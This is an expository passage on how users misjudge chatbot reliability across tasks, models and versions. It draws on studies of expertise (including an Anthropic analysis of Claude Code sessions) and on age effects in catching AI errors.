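Even a user who judges a chatbot's accuracy correctly may misjudge it when the model or the task changes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 80 questions about cooking, which it answers with 95 per cent accuracy, and 20 about tenancy law, which it answers with 60 per cent accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 88 per cent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). If the user learns this figure and applies it to every question, they will underestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 7 points on cooking and overestimate it by 28 points on tenancy law, where a mistake could lead to them losing their home.

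Errors that people notice easily can be a poor guide to how well a chatbot does other tasks. Researchers studying automation found that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they could easily have done themselves. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may doubt that it can write code, although the two abilities have little to do with each other. Another user may see it solve a difficult equation and assume it can be trusted with a train timetable.

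The clues that users learn can also change from one model to the next. Someone might learn that one model's vague replies tend to be wrong, then switch to a model that writes with equal confidence regardless of its internal probabilities. Hwang and colleagues' participants carried their view of one companion chatbot over to another. If people also carry over their view of a chatbot's reliability, they will start with the wrong expectations whenever two products differ, and some of what they learned may no longer apply after each new version.

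Knowledge of the task should carry over between models better than knowledge of a model's habits, because a lawyer can recognise bad legal advice from any chatbot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if there was evidence, such as passing tests, that it had succeeded. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or higher expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts.

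These figures may exaggerate the value of expertise. A language model rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Sessions in which the user caught an error would therefore tend to be rated as expert, which makes it less surprising that experts recovered from errors. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from self-rated expertise. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50 per cent had an AUC of 0.60 on it, compared with 0.58 for the others. Actual knowledge of a subject may affect checking quite differently from the belief that one has it.

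### Older and younger users

There is little evidence on whether age changes how practice affects trust and checking. The undergraduates in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were 22 on average. Steyvers and colleagues included people aged 18 to 79, and the average age in the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues was 40, but the main results of both studies combine all ages. Anthropic's figures compare users by experience or expertise, not by age.

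In the 2000s, some automation researchers thought that older adults were more susceptible to a machine's errors. They suggested that older people were less familiar with computers and so less aware that computers can be unreliable. They also suggested that cognitive changes made errors harder to interpret, and that people who had lost confidence in their own performance relied on the machine instead.

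These explanations lead to different predictions for chatbots. If the age difference came from unfamiliarity with computers, it mainly affected people born before computers were common, and it should shrink as later generations reach old age. If it came from cognitive changes, people who are now 30 and good at spotting a chatbot's mistakes could become worse at it by 75. Older people may also know more about the subject they are asking about, and so catch errors that a younger user would accept.

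Researchers could start with existing data. Fernandes and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues both asked participants their age and published their data. If the published files include age, anyone could check whether older participants overestimated more or discriminated less well. This comparison would not separate the effects of age from those of birth year, and it would need to account for how much each participant had used chatbots before.
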